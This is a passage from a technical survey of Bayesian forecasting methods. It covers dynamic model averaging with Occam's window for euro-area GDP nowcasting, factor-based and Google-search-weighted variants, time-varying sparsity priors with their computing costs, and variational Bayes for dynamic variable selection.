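Onorante and Raftery tested the method by nowcasting year-on-year GDP growth in the euro area, which means estimating growth for the current quarter before the official figure appears. Their data began in 1997, and the test covered the 45 quarters from early 2003 to early 2014. The candidate predictors included five lags of GDP growth, industrial production, consumer prices, business surveys, interest rates and measures of financial stress. The text of the preprint mentions 27 candidates, but its list contains 30, the number in the journal version.

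The published results compare each method with a random walk, which forecasts no change in the growth rate. The table lists root mean squared errors, which are the square roots of the MSFEs.

| Method | Error relative to random walk | Largest error relative to random walk | Gain in average log predictive likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2), using two lags of GDP growth | 0.876 | 1.072 | 0.19 |
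| DMA, retained set | 0.515 | 0.487 | 0.67 |
| DMA, expanded set | 0.507 | 0.477 | 0.66 |
| DMS, retained set | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.54 |
| DMS, expanded set | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.41 |

DMA's error was roughly half the random walk's, and averaging over the expanded set barely reduced it further. The gain from DMA was larger in the preprint, with errors of 0.43 percentage points for DMA, 0.88 for the AR(2) and 1.01 for the random walk.

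However, the two benchmarks use only past GDP, while DMA also uses industrial production and other indicators for the current quarter, so much of the gain may come from more recent data. The study also tested single regressions on all the candidate predictors, which performed poorly, but it reported no comparison with a factor model. The nowcasts used revised GDP figures that a forecaster would not have had at the time.

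The test also held the coefficients constant within each regression, although the algorithm re-estimated them every quarter. Only the weights had a forgetting factor, α = 0.99. According to the preprint, a version with time-varying coefficients overreacted to the 2008–2009 crisis and forecast worse. Onorante and Raftery took this as a hint that new predictors had become relevant, rather than that existing relationships had changed. The journal version leaves this result out. Risse and Ohl (2017), in *Using dynamic model averaging in state space representation with dynamic Occam's window*, combined the search with time-varying coefficients to forecast stock and gold markets. They considered such coefficients more necessary there because of periods of high volatility.

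### How many regressions are enough

In the euro-area data, accuracy improved until the retained set reached about 10,000 regressions, or about one in 100,000 of the possible subsets, and then leveled off. Without a cap, the retained set was large at first, shrank as data accumulated, and grew again during the recession. It grew because the rule retains regressions with at least a fraction C of the best weight, and more of them meet that threshold when none clearly leads. The set never exceeded 100,000 regressions and ended at 2,350.

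The starting set of regressions mattered little. The main test began with one-predictor regressions, although DMA soon favored regressions with seven or eight predictors. Starting instead from 100 random eight-predictor regressions gave a relative error of 0.528, compared with 0.515 in the main test.

A harder test used 60 candidate predictors, many with no obvious connection to GDP, and kept the cap at 10,000. The relative error rose only to 0.539, even though the number of subsets grew by a factor of a billion. This is encouraging for forecasters with long lists of predictors. The search found good regressions, but the test doesn't show whether they were the best ones.

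Estimating inclusion probabilities requires a wider search than forecasting does. Some probabilities for rarely useful predictors had not settled even with 50,000 regressions, and Onorante and Raftery suggest raising the cap by a factor of 10 or 100 if these probabilities are of interest. The two versions of their study even report opposite changes in the importance of unemployment after the crisis, with a decrease in the preprint and an increase in the journal article.

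*Fast Bayesian inference for gene regulatory networks using ScanBMA* describes a similar search for static models. The search gives many predictors an inclusion probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because they appear in none of the retained models or in all of them. One correction for a predictor at 100% compares the best model with the same model without that predictor. If the best model is 50 times as probable, the corrected inclusion probability is 50/51, or about 98%.

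### What the search can miss

The window is most vulnerable to an abrupt break. Suppose RM suddenly becomes the best regression in the four-predictor example, while the current set contains only E and UE. The search needs three changes to get from E to RM (adding R, adding M and removing E), so it cannot evaluate RM before the third quarter, and it gets there only if the intermediate regressions stay in the set. Full DMA would already include RM, though perhaps with a very small weight.

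Some predictors are useful only together. The gap between long and short interest rates might predict growth even if neither rate does so alone. Adding just one rate would then bring no improvement, and the search could drop that regression before trying the pair. A lower C makes this less likely but keeps more regressions. The package described in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Economics and Finance with fDMA* lets the user force chosen regressions or predictors into the expanded set every period. This safeguard adds little computation when the forecaster can guess which ones might become useful after a break.

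Onorante and Raftery justify dropping regressions by pointing out that most have weights close to zero, but a billion tiny weights can add up to a large total. If each of a billion excluded regressions had one hundred-thousandth of the best one's weight, together they would have 10,000 times its weight. The window would then give a very different average from full DMA. That difference might even help, because flattening spreads weight over weak regressions, but the euro-area test did not compare the window with full enumeration.

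Judging models one at a time can also discard useful ones. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Non-nested least-squares model averaging*, show why in regressions without time variation. If an average gives weight η to a new model and shrinks its existing weights in proportion, its expected squared error changes by

$$-2s\eta+c\eta^2$$

The number s measures how well moving toward the new model's prediction corrects the average's current error, and c is the expected squared distance between the two predictions. The model helps if s is positive, even if its own error is larger than the average's. For example, if two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, then s = 1 and c = 2.5. Giving the weaker forecast a weight of 0.4 reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6. Real inflation forecasts all miss the same shocks, so their errors are correlated and the gain would be smaller.

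DMA with a window of C = 1/20 would reject the weaker forecast in this example, because the log odds against it would approach 20 at α = 0.99 and the window allows only 3. Full DMA would also give it almost no weight, so the window changes little here. Losing the forecast matters more if the forecaster wants to use the retained models in a method that scores the whole mixture, such as online Bayesian stacking.

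Cui and Yang instead test each proposed model by recalculating all the weights and measuring the error of the resulting average on separate data. Their search can also replace one predictor with another in a single step. In 26 of 32 datasets, it had a lower average error than all six methods that select a single model. They call it "dynamic model averaging," but it is unrelated to the time-series method of the same name and does not use forgetting.

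### Compressing the predictors first

Another way to reduce the number of regressions is to summarize many series with a few factors, usually with principal components analysis. After rescaling the series to the same variance, this method finds the weighted combination that captures the most of their joint variation. DMA then uses the factors as its candidate predictors.

Koop and Korobilis (2009), in *UK Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, sorted 139 monthly series from the Bank of England into eight blocks: international, output, prices, demand, financial, housing, money and labor. They took the first factor from each block, using data available at the time of each forecast. The eight factors, one lag of each, and two lags of the forecast variable made 18 predictors and 262,144 subsets, which they considered too many. They therefore kept the two lags of the forecast variable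 in every regression and included or excluded each factor together with its lag, leaving 2^8, or 256, regressions.

The table shows the MSFEs for 1992 to 2008, with λ = α = 0.99 in DMA.

| Method | Output growth, 1 month ahead | Output growth, 12 months | Inflation, 1 month | Inflation, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA with block factors | 97.5 | 117.5 | 9.6 | 190.0 |
| DMA with λ = 1 | 98.4 | 118.3 | 9.6 | 207.0 |
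| BMA | 105.0 | 120.5 | 10.0 | 234.1 |
| One TVP regression with all the factors | 119.2 | 189.6 | 13.4 | 202.5 |
| TVP regression on two own lags | 104.6 | 120.5 | 9.8 | 961.6 |

One regression with all eight blocks forecast much worse than DMA at most horizons, so compression alone was not enough. Most of DMA's advantage over BMA came from letting the weights change, which gives some support for keeping the coefficients constant in the euro-area test. But letting the coefficients drift reduced the error of year-ahead inflation forecasts by 8%.

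Results are also easier to interpret with blocks than with factors taken from all the series at once. The price and money blocks were often important for inflation, while housing never received much weight. The labor block, which includes unemployment, mattered only at times. Compressing each block into a single candidate also reduces the problem of near-duplicate predictors.

The drawback is that principal components analysis does not use the variable the forecaster wants to predict. Suppose a block contains nine activity series with pairwise correlations of 0.8 and a tenth series unrelated to them. The first factor captures 74% of the block's total variance but gives the tenth series a weight of zero. If only that series predicts inflation, DMA cannot recover its information, no matter how it weights the factors. Keeping a second factor from each of the eight blocks would make such losses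 less likely, but if each factor could enter separately, the number of regressions would rise from 256 to 65,536. Keeping a few promising series as separate candidates instead would add fewer regressions. *Forecasting the Price of Gold Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (Aye, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) similarly combines six global factors with two indexes of financial stress and economic uncertainty. DMA and DMS beat both BMA and a random walk in forecasting gold returns.

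In *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model*, Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio (2024) combine 25 US series into one to four indexes, chosen so that their past values help predict all the series. Their algorithm alternates between a Kalman filter with forgetting, which updates the effects of the indexes, and least squares, which estimates how much each series contributes to them. DMA then averages over the number of indexes and the discount factors. In the simpler version, four numbers of indexes, four values of λ and five variance decay factors give 80 models, compared with 33.6 million subsets of 25 series.

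The results from 1972 to 2023 were mixed. Compared with an index model with constant coefficients and variances, the more elaborate version had a root mean squared error one quarter ahead that was 4% higher for GDP, 3% lower for consumer prices and 4% lower for the federal funds rate. Its density forecasts were clearly better for GDP and the interest rate but not for prices. The indexes' effects can drift, but each series has a fixed share in them, so the model may adapt poorly if a once unimportant series becomes useful.

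Forecasters can also average over factor models, as Eraslan and Schröder (2019) did with DMA for German GDP in *Nowcasting GDP with a large factor model space*. For US GDP, Eraslan and Schröder (2023) later found in *Nowcasting GDP with a pool of factor models* that allowing volatility to change over time seemed to improve point forecasts the most, especially in unstable periods. In *Nowcasting German GDP*, however, a single model with factors did slightly better than averaging across models.

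### Weighting regressions with search data

DMA can use outside information to help identify which predictors matter now. Koop and Onorante (2013) used Google searches for this purpose in *Macroeconomic Nowcasting Using Google Probabilities*. They reasoned that a surge in searches about oil prices could show that oil had become relevant, though it might not show whether prices were rising or falling.

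They studied nine monthly US variables, nowcasting each with the other eight as candidates. For each variable they averaged the search volumes of related terms, 259 in all. Google scales each term from 0 to 100, so dividing by 100 gives a number $z_{jt}$ between zero and one for predictor j. The "Google probability" of regression k is

$$g_{t,k}=\prod_{j\in k}z_{jt}\prod_{j\notin k}(1-z_{jt})$$

With two predictors, oil prices at 0.8 and unemployment at 0.3, the regression with only oil has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The forecast weights then mix these probabilities with DMA's usual flattened weights, written here as $\tilde\pi_{t,k}$:

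$$\pi_{t|t-1,k}=\omega\,\tilde\pi_{t,k}+(1-\omega)\,g_{t,k}$$

At ω = 1 the method is ordinary DMA, and at ω = 0 only the Google searches matter. Even ω = 0.5, the study's intermediate value, gives the searches great influence. With α = 1, this value is equivalent to assuming a 50% chance each month that a new regression, drawn from the Google probabilities, replaces the current one.

This method still runs every regression, but it keeps the list of candidates short. Using the eight search variables as weights leaves the number of subsets at 256, whereas adding them as predictors would raise it to 65,536. The table shows MSFEs for DMS from September 2005 to July 2012, based only on data from 2004 onward.

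| Variable | No search data | Searches as predictors | Searches as weights (ω = 0) | AR(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 23.3 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| Oil price inflation | 10,407 | 10,415 | 8,555 | 11,253 |
| Industrial production | 104.5 | 95.9 | 109.7 | 114.1 |
| Long–short interest rate spread | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.091 | 0.068 |

Search weights reduced the error for inflation by 18% but made the nowcasts of industrial production and the interest rate spread worse. The reduction for inflation was only about 1% with DMA instead of DMS, and at most 3% with DMS when the models used economic data back to 1973. The searches may have helped mainly because there was too little data to learn good weights from past forecasts.

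*Nowcasting growth using Google Trends data* (2023) later found that search terms improved GDP nowcasts early in the quarter, before other data arrived. SKEMA's *Forecasting the present*, however, argues that the gain remains uncertain once researchers properly compare search data with other sources.

Search volume measures attention, which is different from predictive value. Google scales each term to its own peak, so a term with steady interest can have a high value every month even if its predictor is useless. A predictor may also forecast well while few people are searching for it. At ω = 0, a predictor with a search value of zero gets no weight, however well its regressions have been forecasting.

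## Selecting each predictor separately with time-varying sparsity priors

A forecaster can run one regression with all p candidate predictors instead of averaging over many regressions. The prior then pulls each coefficient toward zero or leaves it free, separately at each date. This is the earlier regression with inclusion indicators, except that each predictor's indicator, $s_{jt}$, can change from one date to the next.

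All 2^p predictor sets remain possible at every date, but the forecaster estimates one indicator per predictor instead of listing every set. With 14 candidates and 196 quarters, that means 2,744 indicators, compared with 3.2 million filter updates in DMA. With 119 candidates, there are about 6.6 × 10^35 subsets, but each date adds only 119 indicators.

### Spikes, slabs and continuous shrinkage

A spike-and-slab prior combines two distributions. The narrow one, the spike, describes coefficients that are effectively zero, and the wide one, the slab, describes coefficients that matter. In the simplest version, without time variation, both are normal and centered at zero:

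$$\beta_j\sim N(0,v_0)\ \text{ if } s_j=0,\qquad \beta_j\sim N(0,v_1)\ \text{ if } s_j=1$$

Suppose the spike has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slab has a standard deviation of 1, and both are equally likely in advance. A coefficient of 0.05 then has a 10% probability of belonging to the slab, compared with 42% for 0.2 and over 99.9% for 0.5.

Continuous shrinkage gives each coefficient its own unknown prior variance $v_j$ instead of an indicator. If the data alone give an estimate with a variance of 1, the posterior mean keeps a fraction $v_j/(1+v_j)$ of that estimate, which is 1% for $v_j=0.01$ and 99% for $v_j=100$. The horseshoe prior, a popular choice, favors these extremes. In its standard form, it gives a 20% probability to keeping less than a tenth of the estimate and the same probability to keeping more than nine-tenths.

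The estimates get close to zero but never reach it exactly. Kowal, Matteson and Ruppert (2017) defend this compromise in *Dynamic Shrinkage Processes*, arguing that exact spike-and-slab selection becomes intractable with even a moderate number of predictors. The two approaches also have much in common. *Triple the gamma* (2019) examines how closely one family of continuous priors resembles the spike-and-slab priors used in BMA.

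### Switching predictors on and off

Chan and coauthors introduced time-varying dimension models in 2012. These models specify a random process for the whole set of indicators $s_{jt}$, and predictor j leaves the regression when $s_{jt}$ becomes zero. The calculation can still involve all 2^p subsets, as Kalli and Griffin (2014) point out in *Time-varying sparsity in dynamic regression models*, so Chan and coauthors suggested allowing far fewer. Kowal and colleagues describe the estimated versions as even more limited, with each variable either included at every date or excluded at every date.

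Nakajima and West's latent threshold model (2013) avoids a separate process for the indicators. It gives each predictor a hidden coefficient $b_{jt}$ that drifts around a long-run mean $c_j$, and sets the actual coefficient to zero whenever the hidden one is small:

$$\beta_{jt}=\begin{cases}b_{jt}&\text{if }|b_{jt}|>d_j\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad b_{jt}=c_j+\phi_j(b_{j,t-1}-c_j)+e_{jt}$$

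This produces exact zeros but rules out small nonzero effects, since an active coefficient always exceeds the threshold $d_j$ in absolute value. While the predictor is inactive, the data show only that $b_{jt}$ lies between $-d_j$ and $d_j$.

A Markov-switching indicator can also choose between spike and slab at each date. *Dynamic sparsity on dynamic regression models* (Uribe, 2020) uses one to switch the variance of each coefficient. The coefficient evolves smoothly in the slab and shrinks toward zero in the spike.

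### A predictor that stops working

Suppose a predictor has a coefficient of 1 for ten years and 0 afterward. The predictor's value alternates between 1 and −1 each quarter. The model's error standard deviation is 0.5, but to keep the comparison simple, let the actual errors all be zero.

With λ = 0.9, the gain of the random-walk model settles at 0.1, so its estimate falls by 10% each quarter after the change. The threshold model uses the same path but sets the estimate to zero when it falls below 0.4. In the spike-and-slab model, the indicator switches with a probability of 5% per quarter. The coefficient is zero in the spike and follows the random-walk path in the slab, and the last column averages over the two.

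| Quarters after the change | Random walk | Threshold | Spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 |

The spike has a probability of about 6% before the first outcome after the change. That outcome has a density of 0.80 under the spike and 0.13 under the slab, which raises the spike's probability to 28%. After four quarters, the probability is 93%.

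The spike-and-slab model adapts fastest because its coefficient can jump from the old value without passing through the values in between. However, a few unusual errors could make it drop a useful predictor. If the errors were not zero, the random-walk estimate would keep fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and a threshold of 0.4 would remove nearly all of this movement.

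By quarter 20, the probability of the spike has fallen back to 77%. The slab's coefficient is close to zero by then, so the spike and the slab fit the data almost equally well. The forecast is almost unaffected, but anyone reading the inclusion probability might think the predictor was becoming useful again.

These calculations simplify the published methods, which can estimate the threshold or the switching probability and use later data to revise the whole path.

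### Linking the indicator to the previous coefficient

The dynamic spike-and-slab process of Rockova and McAlinn (2017), in *Dynamic Variable Selection with Spike-and-Slab Process Priors*, makes a predictor more likely to stay active if its last coefficient was large. In the version they estimate, the spike is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and the slab is centered near the previous coefficient:

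$$\beta_{jt}\sim\text{Laplace at }0\ \text{ if } s_{jt}=0,\qquad \beta_{jt}\sim N(\phi\beta_{j,t-1},v)\ \text{ if } s_{jt}=1$$

The probability of the slab depends on which distribution better explains the previous value:

$$\Pr(s_{jt}=1\mid\beta_{j,t-1})=\frac{\Theta f_1(\beta_{j,t-1})}{\Theta f_1(\beta_{j,t-1})+(1-\Theta)f_0(\beta_{j,t-1})}$$

Here $f_0$ is the density of the spike, $f_1$ is the long-run density of the slab, and Θ sets the balance between them. This formula makes the coefficient's long-run distribution an ordinary spike-and-slab mixture, so the user knows what the prior implies far into the future.

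Rockova and McAlinn search for the single most probable set of coefficient paths instead of simulating the posterior distribution. They use a variant of the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the indicators and updating the coefficients. The peak in the Laplace distribution makes many of the coefficients exactly zero. The method gives a point estimate of the coefficients but no measure of their uncertainty.

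The method selected 19 of 119 candidate predictors of monthly US inflation. Ten of these measured housing starts or building permits, nationally and by region, and the two with the largest coefficients were nearly identical measures of weekly working hours. Selecting predictors separately therefore does not solve the problem of near-duplicates. Most of the housing coefficients shrank to zero during the subprime crisis, as they should have if the relationship between housing and inflation broke down.

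### Shrinking the level gradually

Kalli and Griffin replace the on–off indicator with a continuous measure of relevance, $\psi_{jt}$. The coefficient is the product of two independent processes:

$$\beta_{jt}=\sqrt{\psi_{jt}}\,z_{jt},\qquad E[\psi_{jt}\mid\psi_{j,t-1}]=(1-\rho_j)\mu_j+\rho_j\psi_{j,t-1}$$

The process $z_{jt}$ is autoregressive with a variance of 1, and $\psi_{jt}$ is the prior variance of the coefficient at date t. When $\psi_{jt}$ is close to zero, so is the coefficient, and the predictor effectively drops out of the regression. The average relevance $\mu_j$ has its own shrinkage prior, so a predictor can also be irrelevant throughout the sample.

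In the long run, $\psi_{jt}$ has a Gamma distribution whose shape parameter determines how often a predictor is inactive. With a shape of 1, $\psi_{jt}$ is below one-hundredth of its average only 1% of the time. With a shape of 0.2, this rises to 31%, and $\psi_{jt}$ alternates between long periods near zero and sharp bursts.

In a simulation with 200 observations, the coefficient on one of five predictors switched abruptly between 0 and −2. The estimates followed each switch closely, and they stayed near zero for two predictors whose true coefficients were always zero.

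### Shrinking changes instead of levels

Kowal and colleagues apply shrinkage to the changes in a coefficient. Their dynamic shrinkage process lets the typical size of the changes vary over time:

$$\beta_{j,t+1}=\beta_{jt}+\omega_{jt},\qquad \omega_{jt}\sim N(0,e^{h_{jt}})$$

$$h_{j,t+1}=\mu_j+\phi_j(h_{jt}-\mu_j)+\eta_{jt}$$

The log variance $h_{jt}$ is persistent, so quiet periods tend to follow quiet periods. Its shocks $\eta_{jt}$ have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which lets a coefficient stay almost constant for years and then jump. If $\phi_j=0$, the coefficient's changes have independent horseshoe priors.

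Shrinking the change in a coefficient to zero doesn't remove the predictor, because the coefficient stays at its previous level. In the ten-year example, the dynamic shrinkage process would ideally produce one change of −1 followed by a flat line, but the prior doesn't shrink the level of that line toward zero. Even if the model dated the break perfectly, the flat value would still have a standard error of 0.08 after ten more years of data. An error of that size does little harm in one coefficient, but similar errors in a hundred coefficients could spoil a forecast.

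This weakness may matter less in practice. Kowal and colleagues simulated 200 observations with 20 coefficients. Seventeen were always zero, one was constant, one moved between 0, 2 and −2, and one drifted for 100 periods before becoming zero. Their method estimated the coefficients more accurately than Kalli and Griffin's, which shrinks levels. However, the coefficient that moved in steps suits a prior designed for rare changes.

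Because no coefficient is exactly zero, a researcher must decide afterward which predictors matter. Kowal and colleagues did this for 522 weeks of returns on manufacturing stocks by checking whether 95% bands for each coefficient's whole path excluded zero. Of the six candidate factors, only the overall market return mattered for more than brief periods.

The dynamic triple gamma prior of Knaus and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2023), in *The Dynamic Triple Gamma as a Shrinkage Process for Time-Varying Parameter Models*, also acts on changes:

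$$\omega_{jt}\sim N(0,w_j\psi_{jt}),\qquad \psi_{jt}\sim\text{Inverse-Gamma}(c_j,u_{jt})$$

$$E[u_{jt}\mid u_{j,t-1}]=(1-\rho_j)c_j+\rho_ju_{j,t-1}$$

Here $w_j$ scales all the changes in coefficient j, $\psi_{jt}$ raises or lowers their variance at one date, and $u_{jt}$ carries the persistence. A smaller $c_j$ allows larger jumps. (The paper's formula for the expectation leaves out the constant $(1-\rho_j)c_j$, which its other equations imply.)

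Knaus and Frühwirth-Schnatter illustrate the benefit with 100 annual measurements of the flow of the Nile, which dropped around 1898. A model with constant shock variance spreads the drop over several years and fits too much noise in the other years. The dynamic prior produces a sharp drop with little movement before or after it.

Their model also has a shrinkage prior on each coefficient's baseline level. If both this level and $w_j$ are zero, the predictor is excluded at every date. A predictor that was useful for only ten years needs a positive $w_j$ so that its coefficient can change, but the model has no separate mechanism for removing it afterward.

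### What an explicit model offers, and how much tuning it needs

These models assign probabilities to how a predictor's influence can change, whereas DMA's forgetting factor leaves that process unspecified. In the ten-year example, a 5% chance of switching per quarter implies that a predictor stays active for 20 quarters on average. A researcher can also simulate how predictors enter and leave the model in the future.

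Like the Markov-switching model described earlier, these models can use later data to revise their estimates of the past, but the revised estimates are not necessarily more reliable. Kalli and Griffin found that survey expectations helped predict inflation in consumer spending mostly up to the early 1980s, nearly the opposite of the pattern Koop and Korobilis (2009) found with DMA. The studies used different samples and lists of predictors, so comparing their results does not directly test the methods. In Kalli and Griffin's study, eight of 31 predictors were noticeably relevant for inflation in consumer spending, compared with sixteen for the broader GDP deflator.

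Prior settings can also matter a lot. Kalli and Griffin use priors with a mean of 0.97 for both persistence parameters because lower values let the coefficients change too quickly and overfit. At 0.97, a deviation in a predictor's relevance takes about 23 periods, on average, to fade by half. Knaus and Frühwirth-Schnatter cap $\rho_j$ at 0.95 in their application because the process breaks down near 1.

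Rockova and McAlinn fix all the settings of their prior in advance. They tested 24 combinations of settings on simulated data with 50 predictors, only four of which ever mattered. The total squared error in the coefficients ranged from 75 to 469 across the combinations. All 24 beat an ordinary dynamic regression (630), but eight did worse than Kalli and Griffin's method (218).

The settings can also be hard to interpret. With the settings chosen for the inflation forecasts, a predictor has a 95% prior probability of being in the slab if its last coefficient was 1, and a 90% probability even if its last coefficient was zero. Rockova and McAlinn warn that Θ, which they set to 0.98, is a tuning parameter, not the expected share of active predictors. Kowal and colleagues add that the method assumes a known, constant error variance and the same known persistence for every coefficient.

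### Where the computing time goes

These models generally rely on MCMC, except for Rockova and McAlinn's method. Each cycle draws a complete path for every coefficient, then a path for the variances or indicators, and then the remaining parameters. Drawing one date at a time would be slow because a coefficient's values at adjacent dates are so similar that each draw could move only slightly.

Cho, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *dsp*, describe R software for dynamic shrinkage processes that draws the whole path of coefficients at once. Each date's coefficients interact directly only with those of adjacent dates, so computing time grows in proportion to the length of the sample. For this kind of joint draw, it also grows roughly with the cube of the number of predictors, so going from 20 predictors to 400 would multiply the work by about 8,000.

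A chain can also need many cycles because its draws are highly dependent, a problem known as poor mixing. Shrinkage priors make this worse. When a variance is close to zero, the corresponding change must be too, so the sampler has to move between a wide region of plausible values and a very narrow one. Cho and colleagues note that this "funnel" recurs at every date in a dynamic shrinkage process, which is partly why they wrote their own samplers instead of using general software such as Stan.

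The way the coefficients are expressed also affects how efficiently they can be sampled. *Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations* explains that sampling the coefficients directly works better when they vary over time, and sampling standardized deviations from a baseline works better when they are nearly constant. A regression with many candidate predictors usually contains both kinds, and some samplers alternate between the two forms in every cycle. Knaus and Frühwirth-Schnatter found that the obvious way of updating $\rho_j$ mixed poorly, and they improved the mixing by averaging over some of the hidden variables analytically.

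The table gives published run times, which come from different computers.

| Method and source of timing | Predictors | Dates | MCMC cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying sparsity, Kalli and Griffin | 12 | 788 | 12,000 | 5–10 hours |
| Time-varying sparsity, Kalli and Griffin | 31 | 184 | 12,000 | 12–19 hours |
| Time-varying sparsity, Kowal and colleagues | 20, with intercept | 200 | 10,000 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
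| Dynamic shrinkage, Kowal and colleagues | 20, with intercept | 200 | 10,000 | 6 minutes |
| Time-varying sparsity, Rockova and McAlinn | 50 | 100 | 2,000 | 16 minutes |
| Dynamic spike-and-slab, Rockova and McAlinn | 50 | 100 | none | 9–23 seconds |
| Dynamic spike-and-slab, Rockova and McAlinn | 1,000 | 100 | none | 5–17 minutes |

On the same problem and computer, the dynamic shrinkage sampler was about 37 times faster than Kalli and Griffin's. Only the optimization method handled 1,000 predictors. Rockova and McAlinn also tried Kalli and Griffin's sampler on that problem, but could run only short chains, which gave unstable results.

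They also ran it on the 119 inflation predictors, with 2,000 cycles per fit. Its MSFE was more than 600 times that of an ordinary TVP regression. This is probably due more to the short chains than to the prior, since Kalli and Griffin had used six times as many cycles for about a quarter as many predictors.

Testing a method on past data multiplies the computing time. Kalli and Griffin evaluated forecasts for the second half of their inflation sample, which covers 92 quarters. Running a new chain for each quarter would have taken 46 to 73 days if each run had taken as long as the full-sample run. They instead used a particle filter, which carries many simulated values forward and reweights them as data arrive. Rockova and McAlinn could rerun their faster algorithm for each of 180 months.

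Koop and Korobilis (2018) judge that DMA, the latent threshold model and Kalli and Griffin's method do not scale to hundreds of predictors, and they use variational Bayes to avoid sampling.

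## Dynamic variable selection by variational Bayes

Variational Bayes replaces a posterior distribution that is hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. It finds that member by optimization, so it needs no long chain of random draws. Koop and Korobilis (2018) used it to estimate a single TVP regression with hundreds of predictors, each of which can enter or leave at any date.

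### The evidence lower bound

Let θ stand for all the unknowns, which here are the coefficients, indicators and variances at every date. The exact posterior is p(θ|y), and q(θ) is the approximation. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ|y) when θ is drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A forecaster can't compute it directly, because it contains the unknown posterior, but the following identity offers a way around this:

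$$\log p(y)=E_q\big[\log p(y,\theta)-\log q(\theta)\big]+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It requires only the prior and the likelihood, which are both known. The left side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The simpler family usually comes from dividing the unknowns into blocks and treating the blocks as independent of one another in the posterior. This is the mean-field approximation, $q(\theta)=q_1(\theta_1)q_2(\theta_2)\cdots$. The best distribution for block i, given the current distributions of the others, is

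$$q_i(\theta_i)\propto\exp\big(E_{-i}[\log p(y,\theta)]\big)$$

where $E_{-i}$ averages over all the other blocks. With suitable priors, this is a standard distribution such as a normal or a Gamma, and updating it means calculating a few numbers. The algorithm cycles through the blocks until the ELBO stops rising. A Gibbs sampler cycles through blocks too, but with random draws.

Treating the blocks as independent can understate uncertainty. Suppose two coefficients have a joint normal posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, as can happen when their predictors move together. The best approximation with independent coefficients gets both means right but gives each coefficient a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the standard deviations are 44% of their true size.

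The effect on a forecast depends on the predictors' values. The approximation gives their combined contribution a variance of 0.38 whether both equal 1 or one equals 1 and the other −1. The true variance is 0.2 in the first case, so the approximation overstates the uncertainty, and 3.8 in the second, so it greatly understates it. The forecast is therefore most overconfident when predictors that normally move together diverge.

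### Two priors on one coefficient

Koop and Korobilis give each coefficient two priors. One is the usual random walk, $\beta_{jt}\sim N(\beta_{j,t-1},w_{jt})$. The other is a spike-and-slab prior, $\beta_{jt}\sim N(0,v_{jt})$, whose variance depends on the inclusion indicator $s_{jt}$ (written $\gamma_{j,t}$ in their paper). The variance is $\tau_{jt}^2$ if the predictor is in the regression and $0.0001\,\tau_{jt}^2$ if it is not. Multiplying the two normal densities gives

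$$\beta_{jt}=f_{jt}\,\beta_{j,t-1}+\tilde\eta_{jt},\qquad f_{jt}=\frac{v_{jt}}{v_{jt}+w_{jt}},\qquad \tilde\eta_{jt}\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{v_{jt}w_{jt}}{v_{jt}+w_{jt}}\right)$$

The carry-over factor $f_{jt}$ is the share of last quarter's coefficient that is kept before the new data arrive. With w = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 when v = 1, so the coefficient behaves almost like a random walk. When v = 0.0001, the factor is about 0.01, so a coefficient of 0.8 falls to about 0.008 in one quarter.

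Each prior would be complete by itself, and the two imply different values for the coefficient, so multiplying them is a modeling choice that needs justification. Koop and Korobilis derive the combined prior by treating last quarter's coefficient as known, although the data provide only a distribution for it. If they had multiplied the two priors over the whole path, an extra term would remain at each date, and dropping a predictor in one quarter would also pull its coefficient toward zero in the quarter before. Without that term, the model is a coherent autoregression whose persistence depends on the indicator.

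The combined prior lets a predictor leave the regression more easily than it can enter. A predictor can lose 99% of its coefficient in one quarter, but when it returns, the coefficient starts near zero and its quarterly changes have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 (the square root of w). The data could raise w, but the default prior is so strong that even a true jump of 1 in a single quarter should raise the estimate only from 0.01 to 0.015. A predictor that suddenly becomes useful could therefore take several quarters to reach its full effect, unless the data are very informative.

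### One pass of the algorithm

The algorithm begins with rough values for the variances and inclusion probabilities, then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the carry-over factor and shock variance for every predictor and date.
2. Run the Kalman filter forward through the sample, using these values in place of a random walk.
3. Run a smoother backward, which revises the coefficients at each date using later data.
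4. Update the inclusion probabilities and the variances τ², v and w.
5. Update the error variance by variance discounting with δ = 0.8, and smooth it backward too.

It stops when another pass barely changes the ELBO.

In the fourth step, let $m_{jt}$ be the smoothed mean of the coefficient and $\bar s_t$ the estimated share of predictors in the regression at date t. The inclusion probability is

$$\hat s_{jt}=\frac{\bar s_t\,N(m_{jt};0,\tau_{jt}^2)}{\bar s_t\,N(m_{jt};0,\tau_{jt}^2)+(1-\bar s_t)\,N(m_{jt};0,0.0001\,\tau_{jt}^2)},\qquad \bar s_t=\frac{1+\sum_j\hat s_{jt}}{2+p}$$

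where $N(m;0,\tau^2)$ is the normal density with mean zero and variance τ², evaluated at m. Suppose τ² is 8 and half of the predictors are in. A coefficient of 0.05 then has an inclusion probability of 5%, compared with 84% for 0.10 and 99% for 0.12. If only 5% of the predictors are in, the probability for a coefficient of 0.10 falls from 84% to 21%. The algorithm thus becomes stricter when most candidates look useless, much as DMA does when the prior inclusion probability is unknown.

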